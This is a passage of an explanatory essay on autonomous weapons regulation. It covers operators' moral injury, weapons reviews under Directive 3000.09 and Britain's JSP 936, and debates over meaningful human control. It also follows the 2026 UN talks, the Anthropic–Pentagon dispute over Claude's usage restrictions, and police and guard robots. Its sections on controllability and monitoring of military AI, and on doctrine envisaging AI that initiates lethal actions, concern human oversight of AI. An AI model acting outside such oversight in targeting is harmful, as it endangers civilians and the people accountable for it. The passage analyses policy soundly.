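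Alexander's best argument comes from Bernard Williams, who imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would not blame the driver, but we would find it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander. The officer who sent out the aircraft might also feel worse than a bystander about the dead soldiers, even if he had taken every precaution. Alexander also cites Jai Galliott's opposite suggestion that operators could suffer moral injury because the machine left them too little power to act on their own values.

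Alexander calls his account a theoretical exploration, and there are no data yet on the operators of autonomous weapons. The closest evidence comes from drone crews. One study he cites found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft. Other studies found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews, so physical distance evidently does not protect people very well.

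It's hard to say how far this applies to autonomous weapons. Drone crews choose their targets and may watch them for a long time, which probably makes the killing more personal. Someone who launches a loitering munition and loses contact with it may never see whom it kills. Not knowing could spare him some distress, or leave him wondering for years.

Alexander wants chaplains and mental health specialists to take part in decisions about developing and using these weapons, and wants operators to have more training in ethics. A thorough investigation after a wrongful killing might also help, because it could show an operator that he had no real chance to prevent it. But it could also show that his superiors knew about a fault in the weapon and sent it out anyway. Jonathan Shay, the psychiatrist whom Alexander credits with coining the term "moral injury", counted that kind of betrayal as one.

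## What rules now bind armies and police?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but an army that uses one must still obey the law of war. Some governments have added their own rules on testing and approval, which they can change or waive. Police face much stricter limits on killing, because they may not shoot someone merely for belonging to the other side.

### Existing law and weapons reviews

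The people who plan and launch an attack have duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, whatever weapon they use. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. This makes it hard to judge beforehand whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. A commander may still be able to judge this if the weapon searches a small area for a short time, but is unlikely to if it roams a province for a month.

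Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but its own policy also requires legal reviews of new weapons.

Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. The reviewing lawyers can judge most rifles from the design and ammunition, but to judge whether a drone can distinguish soldiers from farmers, they depend on engineers' test results. Those results provide little evidence about rare failures or how the drone will perform in places where it wasn't tested.

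Some reviewers also have less time now. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 as Secretary of War, the Trump administration's title for the Secretary of Defense. Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. These rules seem reasonable for weapons that mostly shoot down other machines, since soldiers may die while they wait for approval. The memo doesn't cover weapons that target people, for which 10 days would be far too short.

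### Before the Pentagon fields a weapon

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 is best known for the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but its rules on testing and approval are more specific. It requires realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get instructions from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's displays and switch its functions on and off.

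The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless the weapon is exempt, as guns like the Phalanx are. Michael Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon when it revised the directive, told Breaking Defense (2023) that a working group would assemble the paperwork but the senior officials would still make the decision.

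These requirements are sensible, but they leave the hardest judgement to the reviewers. The directive sets no maximum error rate, and a single rate would hardly suit both submarines and market towns. Outsiders also can't check how strict the reviewers are. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon.

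In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarises a measure that would require the department to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, describing the weapon and explaining the reasons. Part of the notice could be classified, so the public might learn little.

The directive is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text appears to be public. The memorandum calls for military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A Phalanx crew has that ability in principle, but with a weapon that attacks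 people, the correction might come after the first wrongful killing.

A targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish gives a better idea of where American policy may be heading. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the doctrine states that people currently initiate actions, but it envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

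A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, whose chapter on AI is about the future. The official's statement goes further than the directive requires, but the department could abandon a statement to a journalist more easily than a published rule.

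### Britain's rules on dependable AI

The British Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers military AI in general, from weapons to maintenance programs. The military ethics card *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?* summarises its main requirements. Staff must be suitably qualified and know how the system behaves and where it fails. Designers must make systems transparent and explainable enough for operators to predict what the systems will do. Projects also need an ethical risk assessment and continued monitoring after the system enters service.

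The card, produced with the ministry's own research laboratory, connects these rules with Roff and Danks's worries about trust, and the rules on training and design do resemble the remedies they proposed. But requiring a system to be explainable does not make it explainable. If a drone's designers can't explain it, the rule is useful mainly as a reason to reject the drone.

In 2022 the ministry said that weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. That phrase is about as flexible as the American one, because a commander can't tell from either when a person has to look at the target.

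### What counts as human control

"Meaningful human control" was supposed to be a firmer standard. The advocacy group Article 36 helped popularise the phrase in 2013, and many governments have since adopted it without agreeing on what it requires. On a strict reading, a person must examine and approve each attack, which would rule out every autonomous weapon by definition.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a looser reading in 2018, with two conditions. The weapon's behaviour must track the relevant reasons of the people in charge, so a drone fails this condition if its commander wants to spare civilians and it attacks regardless of who is nearby. The weapon's actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities and their own responsibility for using it. An autonomous weapon could in principle meet both conditions with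 nobody watching it.

The experts who discuss these weapons at the United Nations have mostly taken a practical approach. In a 2021 summary that McFarland quotes, their chairperson listed things that control might involve: limits on time and area, predictable behaviour, trained operators and a way to switch the weapon off. The chairperson added that control need not mean direct, manual control. A drone that searches one valley for twenty minutes would have tight limits on time and area, but its operators couldn't switch it off if it lost contact. The list doesn't settle whether the tight limits would make up for that.

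American officials prefer the word "judgment" to "control". A person can exercise judgment before launch and have no control afterwards, as the operators of a Harpy do. "Judgment" therefore describes how such weapons work more accurately, but it is also an easier standard to meet.

### Control and warranted trust

Engineers tend to approach the same problem through trust, while lawyers mostly ask about control. In the model McFarland describes, the user and the machine have something like a contract. For example, the contract might be that the machine will classify targets as military or civilian and explain its reasons. The user's trust is warranted if it matches the machine's ability to fulfil the contract.

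Some scholars of organisations think trust and control are substitutes, as when a manager checks a trusted employee's work less often. Others think they reinforce each other. The second view seems closer to the truth for weapons. A commander who sets a boundary for a drone has to trust it to stay inside, and has better grounds for that trust if testers have checked the boundary software.

McFarland suggests that the law should set limits without specifying how the machine keeps to them, and that designers should make sure operators never have to trust the machine beyond those limits. This works well for limits on place and time. It is much harder for proportionality, because nobody has turned "excessive" harm into a limit that an engineer could test. McFarland accepts that lawmakers would have to write the limits in terms that suit the way people trust machines, and he says very little work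 exists on reconciling the two approaches.

The American directive already combines control and trust, since it requires both human judgement and tests that would justify trust. The 2026 text from the treaty talks emphasises control much more than trust.

### The treaty talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

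On 5 September 2026, a UN expert group finished three years of work on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the group's final text describes what counts as such a weapon, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. It does not settle whether these elements should become binding rules.

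Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions design and development, and it covers only the law of war, where earlier drafts covered all international law. It also omits ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Without the last four, the text calls for human control but includes almost nothing about how well the weapon must behave once a person has set the limits.

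By then 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument, and 70 of them were members of the convention. Those 70 were about 55% of the members, but the convention decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough.

The next vote took place in New York on 29 October, when 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos* and other news reports attribute the vote to the General Assembly. The ICRC's statement, in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), places it more exactly in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December. Earlier votes provide some comparison:

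| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on rules |

The 2026 resolution asked for more than the 2023 one, so its slightly lower total does not show that support has fallen. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, as Common Dreams notes, but against the 2026 one. Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea also voted against the 2026 resolution, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained. About two weeks after the vote, North Korea boasted of a new torpedo system that uses AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

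The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 November. Khaama Press reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument but could not get consensus. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. Talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November, and Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) says diplomats had spent much of the night on a few words.

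One of those words was "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes the Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, as saying that some delegations objected to it, so the members settled on "develop". The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The two-year period is also a compromise between Washington, which had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding instrument, and the ICRC and campaigners, who wanted a one-year deadline.

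Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. That is true, but any state that resisted binding rules in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

### Why governments disagree

American diplomats have long argued that the law of war already covers these weapons and that autonomy could make attacks more precise. Russia has also held for years that existing law is sufficient. This position has some merit, because the law already forbids attacks on civilians and a government willing to break it might break a new treaty as well. But existing law contains almost nothing about the relationship between people and their weapons, as McFarland observes. Until recently a person usually looked at the target, so the law never had to specify when someone must do so.

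Military advantage is the other reason, and probably the stronger one. A government that expects its enemies to build faster weapons does not want to give up its own. It also can't easily check whether those enemies are complying, since the difference between a drone that needs human permission to attack and one that doesn't may be a software setting. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French institute Ifri told Excélsior that China says it favours binding rules "when the conditions have matured", and she regards the ambiguity as deliberate.

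Countries with a stake in these weapons differ on whether to support a treaty. The Ukrainian site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, lists Ukraine among the states that supported or could accept a new protocol, although few armies depend more on drones. Before the conference, Britain declined to back a binding treaty, according to a newspaper report reproduced by Common Dreams.

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately foresee or control, ban those that target people, and restrict the rest. The evidence about testing supports the first ban quite directly. The second would forbid even an accurate weapon in a trench with no civilians, so it rests more on the difficulty of surrender and on arguments about dignity. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, adds that machines cannot be held accountable for what they do, and that criminals and armed groups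 may get cheap autonomous weapons unless states prohibit them.

Some observers now favour a treaty among willing states, negotiated outside the convention, like the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty could ban more and would not need Russia's consent. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left it because they fear an invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main producers might still make the weapons harder to sell and to defend in public, but it would do less to protect people from Russian or American ones.

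### Anthropic and the Department of War

In the United States, Anthropic tried to limit military use of its AI models by contract. According to its court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using its Claude models in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September 2025 insisted on having them for all lawful uses. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

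Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" a demand for unrestricted access. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepts that the military must make operational decisions but argues that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon's case was also about reliability. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, reports that Anthropic had raised concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Defence officials then doubted whether the software would work as they expected in the next operation. In March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain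 risk, which barred contractors from using its products in their work for the department.

Anthropic challenged the designation under two laws in two courts, with opposite results so far. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one version, finding that the government wanted to make an example of the company for criticising it. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product's function. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, even with "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement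 of restrictions", and a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, who said the ruling "completely validates" the department's position.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. It argued that the judges had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. However, three cases are a small sample, and full courts rarely rehear cases. The designation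 upheld in Washington remains in force for now.

Neither court had to decide whether a language model is fit to choose targets. Each side has reason to worry about depending on the other. A commander cannot rely on software that may refuse an order, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its army fights. But "all lawful uses" is a loose limit while no treaty exists, and the directive is a policy that the department can rewrite. A supplier that thinks its product will kill the wrong people has good reason not to sell it for that use, just as an engineer may refuse to certify a bridge. But the refusal binds only that supplier, and the Pentagon can buy from others.

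The June memorandum is meant to prevent a repeat. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a tool during an operation. It would also prevent a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault from switching the system off without that approval.

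### Police robots

Ordinary policing is governed by human rights law, which is far stricter than the law of war. For example, police may not shoot a suspect who is asleep, though a soldier may attack a sleeping enemy soldier. Under principles that a UN congress adopted in 1990, police may use lethal force intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. The threat must be imminent and lesser means must be inadequate. The expert group's text would add no rules for policing, since it now covers only the law of war.

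An autonomous police weapon would therefore have to identify a person, judge what they were about to do, and judge whether talking, waiting or using less force could stop them. No American police department is known to have used such a weapon, and the best-known cases involve robots that people controlled.

In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and took cover in a college building. After hours of negotiation failed, officers attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and detonated the explosives, killing him. The police chief said other options would have put officers in grave danger. A grand jury later declined to charge anyone.

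The gunman had said he wanted to kill more officers, so the police had a serious argument that the threat continued. But they had also surrounded him, and the robot gave them time, which an officer in a gunfight lacks. If a machine can approach a suspect without risk to anyone, the police lose part of their usual justification for killing him, because no officer needs protection. They would still be justified if he were about to shoot someone else. The robot could also have carried a camera, a telephone or tear gas.

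A California law requires local politicians to approve police policies on military equipment. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and no other option would do. Only a few senior officers could authorise such use, and the robots would have carried explosives and remained under human control. After protests, the board reversed itself a week later, barred lethal use and sent the question back to a committee.

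The first policy was close to the ordinary rule on lethal force, so the protesters were objecting more to the robot than to the rule. Their objection was fair, because police may use a tool sooner if it makes killing safer for them. Still, an absolute ban could lead to more deaths if a gunman were shooting hostages and officers could not reach him. A narrow exception might be justified, depending on how far residents can trust the police to keep it narrow.

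Federal rules on police AI focus more on decisions such as arrests. The Department of Homeland Security, whose agencies guard the American border, forbids its officers to rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches or seizures. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised directive lets the department's chief AI officer allow even prohibited uses, if the exception is consistent with the law and government-wide policy and the officer documents the reasons. The word "solely" also weakens the rule, because an agent who glances at a match on a screen and makes the arrest has arguably added human judgement, though automation bias may mean that he added very little.

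### Guard robots

Private guards generally have no more right to use force than other citizens, and their employer cannot give a robot rights that the guards lack. In 1971, the Supreme Court of Iowa considered a much simpler machine in *Katko v. Briney*. The owners of an empty farmhouse had rigged a shotgun to fire when someone opened a bedroom door, and it badly injured a trespasser's leg. The court upheld damages against the owners because they could not lawfully do with a trap what they could not have done in person.

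An armed guard robot would be better than the shotgun if it could hold fire until someone's life was threatened. Letting it shoot a burglar who threatened only the stock or the robot would still be unlawful in most places. Since a robot has no life to defend, it would almost never have grounds to fire in an unattended warehouse. American aviation law also forbids people to fly drones carrying dangerous weapons without official permission. Unarmed patrol robots like the K5 avoid these problems and mostly raise ordinary questions about safety, privacy and who pays when one knocks over a child.
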